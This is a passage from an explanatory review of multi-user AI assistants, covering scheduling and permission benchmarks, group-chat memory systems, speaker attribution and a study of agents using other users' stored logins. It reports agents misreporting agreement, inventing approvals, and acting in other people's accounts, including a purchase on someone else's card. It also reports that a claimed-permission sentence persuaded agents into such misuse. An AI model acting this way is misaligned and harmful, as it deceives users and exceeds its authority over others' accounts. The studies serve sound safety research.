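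In Yang and colleagues' main example of a scheduling failure, Llama-3-70B bound a constraint to the right person but didn't apply it when choosing a time. The model suggested Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert replied that only 11:00 or 14:00 was possible that day because of system maintenance, and Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. The model then announced that everyone agreed on 10:30. Its message to Rupert acknowledged the maintenance and said it had found a time that worked.

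Other failures come from missing information. GLM-5.3 arranged 85.2% of meetings when everyone stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask them for it.

#### One organiser in place of many participants

Yang and colleagues also replaced the participants with a single organiser who answered from everyone's calendar. The participants' constraints stayed the same, but success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models in both versions of the task. In the version that stated availability at the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate principals.

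The experiment doesn't quite isolate that. The organiser still reports who is free when, so the assistant has the same pairs of people and times to keep straight. But it no longer deals with several people who each answer for themselves, make counteroffers and have to agree. Removing the separate speakers also removes the negotiation, and either change could account for the improvement. An experiment could separate the two effects by having several participants state their hours and accept any time that fits, or by having a single organiser bargain on everyone's behalf.

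The results also depend on which model simulates the users. Success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3 in that role, because GPT-4o-mini followed its negotiating instructions less reliably. Qwen3-30B dropped from 73.8% to 46.2% in the version where it had to ask for availability. Changing the simulator can therefore affect success about as much as switching to a single organiser. The simulator also has more chances to make mistakes in a conversation with six simulated people than in a conversation with one, which may have inflated the organiser's advantage.

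*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to the simulator in a different benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. Real people may be harder to deal with than any of these simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went badly. The usual quality checks don't guarantee a good simulator either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of tests all failed to detect when a simulated user favoured one agent over another. The comparison between models in Muses-Bench is therefore more informative than any particular success rate.

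#### Larger groups

As groups grew from 2 to 20 people, the assistant scheduled fewer meetings successfully and conversations took more turns. The assistant may have had trouble keeping track of more people, but larger groups also have fewer free hours in common. If each person were free at random for half of 20 possible hours, two people would share five of them on average, and five people would share fewer than one. Larger groups also have more replies to collect and more simulated users who could make a mistake. To measure how much of the decline is due to binding, a tester would have to keep the number of suitable hours constant and ask the assistant to list everyone's availability before choosing a time.

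### Moving the checks into software

If models can't reliably enforce permissions, the harness can. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built one for several users and tested it on the instruction and access-control tasks from Muses-Bench. It has four parts:

1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary software, looks up each user's permissions in the stated policy before any model runs.
2. The Mediator, a language model, writes a short plan for each user, such as to grant the request, refuse it politely or defer to someone senior. It can't change the permissions or the order of authority.
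3. A separate Worker, also a language model, answers each user without seeing the other users' conversations.
4. The ComplianceChecker, again ordinary software, inspects every reply before it goes out. If a reply to an unauthorised user contains a protected piece of text, the software replaces the reply with a refusal. In the instruction task, it sends back replies that miss a demand so that the model can revise them.

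All four models that Fan and colleagues tested reached a perfect privacy score. This is limited evidence that the models protect secrets, because the ComplianceChecker searches for the same pieces of text that the score counts. A reply that conveyed the secret in other words would pass the checker and leave the score unchanged.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 92.6 on privacy without the harness and 93.2 with a separate Worker for each user, measured before the final check. The other three models hardly changed either. Separating the users therefore did almost nothing to prevent leaks, which is more evidence that the leaks didn't come from confusing one user with another. It also means that Workers answering unauthorised users must have had the secret in their context. If a harness gave the salary file only to the Worker answering Carla, Dan's Worker couldn't leak it.

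Separation seems to have done more for authorised users. DeepSeek-V4-Pro served 59.7% of them without the harness and 98.9% with it, and the final check never blocked a legitimate answer. The improvement agrees with the Muses-Bench finding that models serve authorised users better when nobody else is present. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, improved from 25.7% to 58.9% but still failed about four in ten authorised users.

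The gains in following instructions were also largest for the weakest model. With conflicting requests, GPT-4.1-nano met 30.9% of the demands without the harness and 78.1% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 87.0% to 97.4%. The ComplianceChecker applies the same tests that determine the score, which in effect lets a model retry after seeing which parts it failed. Those retries added only 6.5 points for GPT-4.1-nano, so most of its improvement came before them.

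GPT-4.1-nano improved almost as much when requests were compatible, from 42.2% to 91.2%, although isolating a user had helped none of Yang and colleagues' four models in that situation. The Mediator may explain the difference, since it restates each person's demands in plain English. The output format could also matter, because a model in Muses-Bench must reply in a structured format and scores zero if it gets the format wrong, whereas a Worker only writes plain text to one person.

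In the access-control task, the harness made about 51 model calls per scenario instead of 6 and used five times as many tokens. It was still slightly faster, at 131 seconds compared with 148, because the Workers run in parallel.

Harness-MU still leaves some decisions to a model. The Mediator has to judge whether Ben's request is compatible with Carla's, and a Worker has to recognise that it should answer an entitled user. Fan and colleagues didn't test it on meetings, where users have to exchange information that separate Workers would keep apart. The harness also doesn't check that the identities and permissions it is given are correct. If it has recorded Dan's account as Carla's, the Gatekeeper will approve his request for the salary file and the ComplianceChecker will let the answer through.

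## Remembering who said what in group conversations

Muses-Bench puts each user's authority and the list of people with access directly in the prompt. In a real office, such facts are spread over months of group chat, often far more text than a context window can hold. The assistant then needs a memory system, software that stores past messages or notes about them and retrieves a few when someone asks a question. If the notes leave out who was speaking, or the search returns a colleague's messages, the model can't tell whose fact it has.

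*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), built by a different team from Muses-Bench, tested eight search and memory systems on this problem. It used 120,000 invented workplace messages, divided equally between technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing, with 6 to 18 people in each field. Each person had a fixed role, tone and level of expertise. For each message, software chose the writer, the project and, for replies, the earlier message, and then GPT-5 wrote the text. To make the chat less tidy, about 5% of messages contained a deliberate mistake, a quarter of replies expressed disagreement, and some decisions changed partway through a project. GPT-5 also rated the messages close to real group chats on most measures, though a model's ratings may well be biased toward its own writing.

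### Why the answer depends on who asks

When an assistant has only one user, the right answer depends on the question and on what is in memory. In a group it also depends on the asker:

answer = f(question, asker, memory)

"What is my budget?" has four correct answers in the office table, depending on who asks. The meaning of a word can also depend on the speaker. For example, "token" can mean a piece of text to someone working on language models and a login credential to someone designing a computer system.

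GroupMemBench has six types of question:

- Multi-hop questions require information from several messages.
- Update questions are about a decision that changed.
- Ambiguity questions use the asker's term for something that the relevant message calls by another name.
- First-person questions refer to the asker only as "I" or "my".
- Temporal questions are about dates and times.
- Abstention questions have no answer in the chat, so the assistant should say it doesn't know.

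Two of the systems search the original messages. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks them by the words they share with the question, and embedding search ranks them by how close their meaning is to the question's. The other six process the messages first, for example by extracting short facts (Mem0), writing linked notes (A-Mem) or building a network of people and topics (GraphRAG and HippoRAG). This table shows the percentage of questions each system got right.

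| System | Multi-hop | Update | Ambiguity | First-person | Temporal | Abstention | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40 | 25 | 14 | 41 | 55 | 78 | 43 |
| Embedding search | 36 | 23 | 22 | 47 | 33 | 75 | 38 |
| GraphRAG | 12 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 67 | 21 |
| Mem0 | 22 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 17 | 83 | 26 |
| MemGPT | 23 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 12 | 78 | 28 |
| A-Mem | 35 | 22 | 26 | 47 | 23 | 68 | 35 |
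| HippoRAG | 40 | 27 | 30 | 43 | 30 | 75 | 40 |
| Hindsight | 42 | 18 | 38 | 41 | 55 | 77 | 46 |

Only Hindsight beat BM25 overall, even though BM25 costs almost nothing to set up and some of the other systems cost up to $51 per field. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a baseline agent with a search tool had answered wrongly, so the low scores don't mean that these systems fail most everyday questions. The memory systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to process the messages, and GPT-5 answered the questions. A stronger model might lose less information when it writes the notes.

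Only the ambiguity and first-person questions depend directly on who is asking. A wrong answer to an update question is more likely to be an outdated value, and Mem0 did especially badly on these questions because it stored new statements alongside obsolete ones. On first-person questions, A-Mem's notes did no better than embedding search. Judging from the scores, there were only 49 first-person questions, so the gap between 47% and BM25's 41% is three questions.

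Of the ambiguity questions for which the system had found the right message, GPT-5 still got fewer than 40% right with nearly every system. It may have missed that the asker and the message's writer were using different words for the same thing, but some questions may also have been unclear. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 99, which supports the grading but doesn't show that the questions were clear.

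### One question, eight systems

In the finance chats, a compliance officer asks who "I" need to get to agree on formatting rules for a particular risk. The answer is Finance and Data Engineering, which the officer named in an earlier message.

| System | What it retrieved | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | the officer's message, in second place | correct |
| Embedding search | the officer's message, in seventh place | correct |
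| Hindsight | a note naming the officer and both teams | correct |
| Mem0 | notes on other people's messages, some cut down to a topic | Legal, Risk and Reporting |
| A-Mem | three posts by a data analyst | none |
| HippoRAG | posts by two colleagues | both teams, plus quality assurance and others |
| MemGPT | posts by two colleagues | both teams, plus five other groups |
| GraphRAG | a summary of a whole area of discussion | both teams, plus quality assurance |

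One post HippoRAG found was by a systems lead who wanted Finance, Data Engineering, quality assurance and the template owners to review the formatting. The longer list would have been about right if the systems lead had asked the question.

The wrong answers have different causes. With Mem0, the fact was missing and the model gave a plausible guess. With A-Mem, the search missed the officer's message and the model gave no answer. The answers from HippoRAG and MemGPT are closer to swap errors, because they attributed to the officer requirements that colleagues had stated. But the model never received the officer's message, so it may have been guessing from the posts it had rather than confusing one person with another.

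Yang and colleagues report only whether each system found the relevant message, not what share of errors attributed one person's fact to another. Among questions with an answer in the chat, systems failed to find the message for 41% to 79%, and found it but answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. Either group could include wrong-person errors. Counting them would require checking whether each wrong answer was true of somebody else in the chat.

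### How notes and searches lose the speaker

A memory system can omit who said something when it writes its notes. If Ben writes "I need Ana and Carla to agree before Friday", the system might record only "agreement needed before Friday". The model can't work out later who needed whose agreement, however well it reasons.

Systems built for one user often treat a statement that contradicts an earlier one as a correction. If Ana writes that Friday is bad for meetings and Ben then writes that Friday is best, such a system may replace Ana's statement with Ben's. Each statement is true for the person who wrote it, but the system would then have only Ben's preference and might apply it to Ana.

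A search can miss the right speaker's message even when every message has a name on it. A-Mem's notes named their writers, but the search returned three similar posts by one person. Posts by someone who writes often about a topic can crowd out a colleague's single mention of it. First-person questions make this worse because "I" gives the search no name to match. Adding the asker's name to the search could help, but not when the relevant fact is in someone else's message.

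### Who said it and whom it concerns

Suppose Ana writes, "Ben can't travel on Friday." Ana is the source, but the statement is about Ben. If the assistant stores it as a fact about Ana, it has made a swap error and may cancel the wrong ticket. If it stores it as something Ben said, it has the right traveller but mistakes a colleague's report for Ben's own statement.

The same can happen with an approval. If Dan writes "Carla has approved the order", Dan is the only source for that claim. An assistant that records Carla as the source has a record of an approval she may never have given, as Claude Code did with its invented messages.

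Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, built a memory system that stores the source and the person concerned, whom they call the owner, in separate fields. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software saves every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel.
2. A language model called the Writer reads each new stretch of chat and writes short notes, each with a source, an owner and a link to the original messages. A group decision has the group as its owner, even if one person announced it.
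3. When a fact changes, the system adds a new note and links it to the old one, which it keeps.
4. To answer a question, it works out whose notes it needs. For Alice's view of Bob, it looks for notes with Alice as the source and Bob as the owner, and adds relevant original messages.

Zheng and colleagues tested SpeakerMem-R1 with each of two language models on three sets of invented conversations, GroupMemBench, SocialMemBench and EverMemBench. SocialMemBench has 1,031 questions about 43 social groups, including what members think of one another and who doesn't follow the group's habits. EverMemBench has 2,400 questions about people working together across several groups as their decisions change.

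| Benchmark | Model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best other system | Whole conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9% | 44.6% (BM25) | too long |
| GroupMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7% | 46.2% (BM25) | too long |
| SocialMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 56.8% (A-Mem) | 69.4% |
| SocialMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4% | 61.3% (HippoRAG) | 71.3% |
| EverMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9% | 52.5% (BM25) | too long |
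| EverMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0% | 57.6% (HippoRAG) | too long |

The gains are smaller with GPT-5.6-luna, and BM25 does better on GroupMemBench. The 69.2% on SocialMemBench with DeepSeek comes from a version without an optional second search, and the usual version scored 64.9%. A short conversation may not need a memory system, since giving the model the whole text worked at least as well.

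#### Did separating source and owner help?

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Removing the original messages lowered accuracy by 15 to 27 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and removing all the notes lowered it by 6 to 14. Removing only the notes about individuals lowered it by 5 to 7 points, and removing only those about the group lowered it by 4 to 6. None of these tests kept the notes but removed the source and owner fields, so they can't show how much the separation contributed.

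Scores by question type give some indirect evidence. SocialMemBench has a category about what one member believes about another, where separate fields should help most. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 got 80% of these questions right, compared with 72% when the model had the whole conversation. With DeepSeek, the difference was only about two points. On GroupMemBench's ambiguity questions, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 39% with GPT-5.6-luna and BM25 scored 19%, but both scored 49% on first-person questions. BM25 scored higher overall because it did better on dates and was more likely to report that the chat contained no answer.

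SpeakerMem-R1 also did badly when it had to give every member's position on an issue. It got at most 9% of these questions right, and no model got more than 18% right, even with the whole conversation. One wrong or missing person can make the whole answer wrong, as in the office table, where all twelve bindings have to be right.

The researchers also trained a small open model with 3 billion parameters to act as the Writer. During training, a note could earn credit for matching a reference note only if it had the same source and owner. They scored the notes about each person separately and combined the scores:

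score = 0.8 × (average over all people) + 0.2 × (lowest score for anyone)

If the notes about Ana, Ben and Carla were perfect and those about Dan scored 0.2, the average would be 0.8 and the combined score would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The second term penalizes notes that neglect someone who rarely speaks. This training raised accuracy on 305 questions from 57.4% to 68.2%, close to the 71.5% with DeepSeek as the Writer. The training also rewarded valid formatting and correct final answers, so scoring each person separately may explain only part of the gain.

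### Complaints about a deployed assistant

All three benchmarks use invented conversations. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present GroupAssistBench, which covers 80,299 messages from real conversations in 50 Chinese chat groups that already had an assistant. The groups were planning trips, taking classes, sharing hobbies or working on projects.

To find out what annoyed users, researchers searched five groups for negative reactions sent immediately after one of the assistant's replies. Of the 423 candidate reactions, 97 were corrections or objections about the group or its members.

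| What the assistant did | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Distorted a fact it had recalled | 24 |
| Misread a member's current state | 23 |
| Broke an explicit agreement or ignored a member's constraint | 21 |
| Contradicted a settled plan or an earlier statement | 17 |
| Used an outdated value | 12 |

None of these categories specifically covers facts attributed to the wrong person. One user wrote "not three, I did four sheets", and the assistant could have reached "three" by miscounting or by using somebody else's total. The numbers also don't measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. A wrong attribution may be particularly easy to miss if the person it concerns isn't reading the chat.

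Chen and colleagues found wider evidence of attribution errors in their review. Assistants in groups misidentified who was speaking and who was being addressed, repeated answers that another participant had already given, and merged several people's beliefs or vocabulary. The review lists 118 risks of different kinds, 94 of them supported by evidence from the studies themselves, such as interviews, experiments and system tests. This evidence makes it credible that these failures happen in practice, but it doesn't show how often they happen in deployed products.

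#### Recalling a fact and using it

GroupAssistBench tests recall with questions such as which restaurant a group chose. It tests the use of remembered facts with requests such as writing a reminder or a plan, where a good reply has to respect facts that the request doesn't mention. The recall score is the share of required facts that the answer includes. The use score adds positive points for meeting the request's criteria and negative points for errors, then divides the total by the maximum.

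EverMemOS, the memory system with the best recall, recovered 62% of the facts when running on GPT-5.6-terra, compared with 57% when the same model had the full conversation. But it scored 0.25 on using the facts, compared with 0.43 with the full conversation. The full-conversation score fell from 0.51 when a request depended on one fact to 0.30 when the group had changed its mind about something.

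Because different requests need different facts, Hu and colleagues also tested 497 facts both with a question that asked for the fact directly and with another request that required it. For 21% to 27% of these facts, memory systems recalled the fact when asked directly but failed to use it in the other request. The range was 11% to 16% for models given the full conversation. When a memory system left a fact unused, the fact was in the model's input 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, the system hadn't retrieved it for that request.

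The wording of a request also affected whether memory systems used a fact that was in their input. They used it 51% of the time when the researchers had written the request, but only 30% of the time when it came from a real group member. The researchers' requests were about the fact's subject, while group members' requests often didn't hint at it.

Unused facts aren't necessarily binding errors. EverMemOS declined to answer 25 of 60 requests in one sample, which probably accounts for much of its low score. The automatic judge also missed some paraphrased facts in the replies, so the true share of unused facts is somewhat lower.

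Two of the published examples come closer to confusion between people. In one, the question was what three members had said about a video. One was stunned, another found the sound harsh and the third was frightened. xMemory matched each reaction to the right member, but LightMem attributed them to the wrong members and added unrelated details. In the other, five people were travelling to an event in one car while Member B stayed behind. LightMem suggested that B could join the group separately and that someone could arrange another vehicle, and scored 2 out of 10. The model may have lacked B's plans rather than mixed B up with someone else, because 74% of the unused facts in LightMem's case had never reached it.

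Hu and colleagues then added a step that turns the retrieved facts into constraints before the model replies. For each fact, the model records whom it affects, when it applies, whether it is current and the exact words that support it, and ordinary software checks the quotation. This raised the use scores of three memory systems by 0.02 to 0.04. These gains are small and could come from any of the recorded details, not just the person affected. EverMemOS reached 0.28, still far below the 0.43 with the full conversation.

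### Speech

A text chat normally labels each message with the account that sent it. An assistant listening to a meeting has to identify speakers from the audio, so it may attribute a sentence to the wrong person before the sentence reaches any memory system. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a nearby person, or someone with a similar voice, changed another user's request or gained access to information meant for that user.

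*MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors more directly than any of the text benchmarks. It has 2,300 multiple-choice questions about recordings of phone calls, meetings, podcasts and films. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones: something true of another speaker, something invented, and a claim that the answer is unknown. The wrong answer a model picks indicates what kind of mistake it made.

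On questions that require reasoning about the conversation, stronger models' errors shifted towards the wrong speaker.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong-speaker share of errors | Wrong-speaker share of all answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 38% | 18% | 11% |
| MiMoAudio | 64% | 53% | 19% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84% | 67% | 11% |

The last column multiplies each model's error rate by its wrong-speaker share. It suggests that Gemini-3-Flash chose the wrong speaker about as often as Qwen3-Omni but made far fewer other mistakes. Qwen3-Omni often erred by choosing "unknown" instead. The estimates are rough because each model's published shares don't add up to 100%, and Sun and colleagues don't state exactly what they are shares of. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may favour Gemini models, although people checked and revised them all.

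An assistant that remembers several meetings must also recognise each speaker's voice from one meeting to the next. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, point out that a missing word leaves a gap in the record, whereas a misattributed word can attribute one person's commitment to another. The usual test matches labels to people separately for each recording, so it counts no error if a system calls Carla "Speaker 1" on Monday and Dan "Speaker 1" on Tuesday. A memory built from those transcripts would combine Carla's and Dan's statements under one name.

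Vispute and colleagues instead match each label to one person across all the recordings and then calculate

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

A word attributed to the wrong person counts as an error even if the system transcribed it correctly. The system from the researchers' own company averaged a 47% error rate on recordings of office meetings, with and without added noise, and dinner parties. The next best system averaged 55%. These rates also include wrongly transcribed and missing words, so they don't show how much speech the systems attributed to the wrong person.

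## Using another user's password from shared memory

A note that doesn't record whom it belongs to is more dangerous when it contains a password. Suppose the office assistant changes a flight for Ana and saves her airline login in a memory that the whole office shares. A week later, Ben asks it to change his own flight. If the memory system retrieves Ana's login and the assistant uses it, the airline's website will accept the login, and the assistant may change Ana's booking instead of Ben's.

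Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested when agents make this mistake. They used AppWorld, which simulates apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo and has 99 invented users. In each task, an agent writes code to do something for one user, whose name, email address and phone number appear at the start of the prompt. The agent can always look up that user's own passwords, so it never needs anyone else's.

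### Exposure, use and harm

Three things have to happen before shared memory does damage in another person's account:

1. The memory system puts someone else's login into the prompt (exposure).
2. The agent acts in that person's account (use).
3. Something in the account changes (harm).

So and colleagues measured the second event by checking whose account each of the agent's calls acted in, and the third by comparing the other person's account before and after the run. The probability of harm is then a product:

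P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(harm, given use)

The formula assumes that an agent can enter another user's account only with a login from its prompt, and that an account can change only while someone is logged in as its owner. Both assumptions fit the AppWorld results. In 500 runs without memory, no agent entered another user's account, and in the 675 runs where no agent logged in as another user, no other user's account changed. The second assumption would fail in an office where people share files, because Ben could alter Ana's documents from his own account.

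Every prompt in the main experiment contained another user's login. Claude Sonnet 5 used an unlabelled login in 31 of 35 runs, and the other user's account changed in 15 of those 31. The probability of harm was therefore 15/35, or 43%. This measure misses harm that leaves the account unchanged, such as reading a stranger's mail.

### Often exposed, seldom used

So and colleagues stored all 763 different successful logins from the 99 users' histories as notes in one shared memory. For each of 414 tasks, they retrieved the five notes that best matched the user's name and request. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those five notes included someone else's login for that app. With other ways of writing and searching the notes, this share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.

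Agents rarely used the logins they found for other people. DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. The difference between those three and the zero it scored with only the right user's notes in the store is within chance. Sonnet used another person's login in none of 30 tasks.

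A language model's own notes caused no misuse either. This is weak evidence of safety for notes that didn't state the password's owner, because a usable password belonging to another user appeared among the top five in only 7 of 60 tasks. When the notes stated the owner, such a password appeared there in 57 tasks, and neither DeepSeek nor Sonnet used any of them.

Misuse became common when So and colleagues presented the retrieved logins as the user's own records. DeepSeek used another person's login in 8 of 60 tasks when it was given five such records, and in 34 to 36, depending on the run, when it was given only the best match. A designer who limits the search to one result to save money could therefore make the agent less safe, because the agent would have no other logins for comparison.

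### One login replaced

In the main experiment, So and colleagues gave each agent a memory containing the user's own logins for several apps, but replaced a login the task needed with another user's working login. They then varied only the wording of the notes. In one task, Denise wanted to star the Gmail threads to or from her coworkers, but the Gmail login in memory belonged to Norman.

A record gave the app, username and password on one line, under a heading that described the logins as coming from "my previous sessions" and invited the agent to use them directly. A narrative note instead described an earlier session logging into Gmail with a certain username and password. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other person's account.

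| Wording | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record, owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Same, with a warning in the heading | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Narrative note, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Narrative note, owner named | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

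Rewriting a password record as a narrative note cut misuse from 209 to 60 of 245 runs, although neither version named the password's owner. The note also had a plainer heading and no invitation to log in, and any of these changes could have helped. Naming the owner in the note cut misuse further, to 1 run.

The study's main result, which includes an earlier set of 30 tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet, is that misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 hardly ever used the unnamed narrative notes, and they account for 105 of the pairs but only one of the 92 cases. For the other four models, misuse fell from 91 of 200 paired runs to 1.

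#### Which names help

The agents might simply have noticed that Norman's name resembled the username in the note. To test this, So and colleagues used 35 tasks on a phone app whose usernames are phone numbers. DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the other user's login in 17 runs when the logins' owners weren't named, and in none when they were. Naming only the owner of the other user's login also eliminated misuse. Naming the owner only on the user's own logins left four cases of misuse for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet.

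The agent also has to know whom it is working for. When So and colleagues removed the line that identified the user, agents used logins with a named owner in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 when the line was there.

The models misused passwords less often when the owner's name came before the login than when it came after. DeepSeek did so in 4 runs and Sonnet in 3 when the owner was in a field before the login, compared with 23 and 28 when the name followed in brackets. Because a model can draw only on earlier text, a name that comes first could become part of how it represents the login, much as binding IDs link Alice to France. But the two records also differ in grammar, so position may not fully explain the result.

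A general rule reduced misuse less than labelling the record with the login owner's name. So and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person making the request. On unlabelled records, misuse fell from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. An agent can't follow that rule reliably if the record doesn't show whose login it is.

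#### What the names cost

When memory contained only the user's own logins, agents with named narrative notes completed fewer tasks than agents with no memory. Out of 35 tasks, DeepSeek completed 25 instead of 30, Sonnet 15 instead of 19, and GPT-5.4 17 instead of 20. The combined drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though So and colleagues didn't correct this result for the many other tests they ran.

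With these notes, agents looked up the password again in 14 to 26 runs, against 8 or 9 with tagged records. They did so about as often with narrative notes without names, so the narrative form seems to have caused the extra look-ups. The look-ups don't explain the lost tasks, though, because agents with no memory looked up the password in every run and completed more tasks. When records began with a field naming the owner, DeepSeek and Sonnet looked up the password in only 10 runs each. That format therefore prevents most misuse and keeps stored logins useful.

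When memory contained a wrong login, names in the notes helped agents finish their tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 19 tasks with named narrative notes and 10 with unnamed ones.

### A successful purchase on someone else's card

Andrew asked for a pair of gift-wrapped earbuds from Amazon, and the agent's memory contained Katie's Amazon login with her name at the end. DeepSeek logged in as Katie, charged her saved card and had the earbuds sent to her saved address. The run passed all nine tests in AppWorld's official check.

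DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed the official check in 29 runs while using another person's account. So and colleagues had detailed logs for 28 of these runs. In 20 of the 28, the agent sent commands that could change the other person's account, and in 19 the account changed. The check accepts the requested result even in the wrong account, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have counted Katie's purchase as a success.

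The agents seldom noticed that they were in someone else's account. In the earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek checked the account's profile after 12 of 98 logins to another user's account, and Sonnet after 5 of 116. Agents that misused another person's Amazon account often changed it, while those that misused a Gmail account usually only read the mail.

### Where the link was lost

When a record doesn't label whose login it contains, an agent that uses Norman's login for Denise is following the record, though it looks as though it has confused two people. The software didn't note that the login was Norman's when it wrote the record, and the text presents it as one from the user's own sessions. The only sign of a problem is that the username doesn't match Denise's details.

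A test with deliberately wrong labels supports this explanation. When So and colleagues put the requesting user's name in the owner field of another user's login, DeepSeek used the login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30, about as often as when the record had no label. In a rerun with the correct owner in that field, DeepSeek used it 7 times and Sonnet twice. Both models mostly acted on whatever owner the record stated. When the wrong name was in narrative notes, DeepSeek used the login 13 times and Sonnet 19.

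Adding the user's own login is an even better test for confusion between people, because a model that tends to swap logins should still make mistakes when it has one for Denise and one for Norman. Misuse of unlabelled records fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet, so both models could pick the right login when it was there.

The records with a name at the end are harder to explain, because Sonnet used the login in 28 runs even though the text named the correct owner. It may have failed to connect the name to the login, or it may have made the connection and followed the invitation in the heading anyway. The warning in the heading helps to separate these possibilities, because it cut DeepSeek's misuse from 23 runs to 1 by mentioning only that earlier sessions were sometimes for other users. DeepSeek didn't start avoiding all stored passwords, since it looked up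 its user's own password in 9 runs on clean memory with or without the warning. So it could usually tell the logins apart, but without the warning it lacked a reason to act on the difference.

That explanation fits gpt-oss-120b less well, because it still used another user's login in 23 runs after the warning. Asking the model whose login it had just used would show whether it had lost the binding between login and user or ignored it.

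In 3 of 105 runs with named narrative notes, the agent made something close to a swap error by first trying the user's own username with the other person's password. In one of these runs, Sonnet tried Denise's username with Norman's password, Gmail rejected the combination, and Sonnet then looked up Denise's password. Nobody's account changed, but Sonnet had sent Norman's password to Gmail under Denise's name.

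### A compiler that overwrote the bills

So and colleagues describe the agent as a confused deputy, a program that has authority from one person and uses it for another. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the company's compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics.

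The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler had authority from the company to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, and it couldn't specify which it was using. Hardy considers having it check the file name, but that would require a list of every sensitive file, and somebody might have a good reason to write to the billing file's directory. Hardy prefers a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

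The flight case has the same structure. The assistant acts on Ben's request with the authority of Ana's login, and nothing requires the two to belong to the same person. A password works for anyone who enters it, so the airline can't correct the mistake. If the office were built on Hardy's idea, Ben's request would give the assistant access only to Ben's airline account.

Unlike Tymshare's user, who named the billing file, Ben never asked for Ana's account. The memory system returned it because it resembled what he needed.

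### Separate stores and ownership checks

Owner names reduce the chance that an agent uses an exposed login, but the login is still in the prompt. Partitioned memory, which gives each user a separate store, removes the exposure. In So and colleagues' tests, it didn't noticeably reduce task completion. DeepSeek completed 46 or 48 of 60 tasks with only the right user's notes, depending on how the notes were worded, and 46 with no memory. An agent that couldn't look up passwords might depend more on its memory.

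A shared store can also check ownership whenever it returns a note. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, call this principal-scoped retrieval. For any question *q* from a person *p*, it requires

notes returned for (q, p) ⊆ notes that p may currently read

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. The survey describes an experiment called *MemLeak* in which each of three measures stopped leaks between users: separate stores, a filter on recorded owners, and a check on the notes about to enter the prompt.

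Both kinds of check depend on knowing who owns a note. To recover missing owners, So and colleagues gave a language model a list of all 99 users. The model identified the owner of 69% of the notes that didn't name one, but it identified no owner whose username was a phone number. A filter based on its answers stopped DeepSeek from misusing logins, but left no notes for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks. Software can avoid this guesswork by recording the logged-in account as the owner when it saves each note.

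A written name can't replace these checks, because people can persuade an agent to use someone else's login despite it. When So and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed permission to manage the other person's account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8. Without the sentence, neither model did so in any run. The name also let them identify which login to use. If Dan claimed to manage Carla's account but the store returned only his own logins, the assistant would have no login of hers to misuse.

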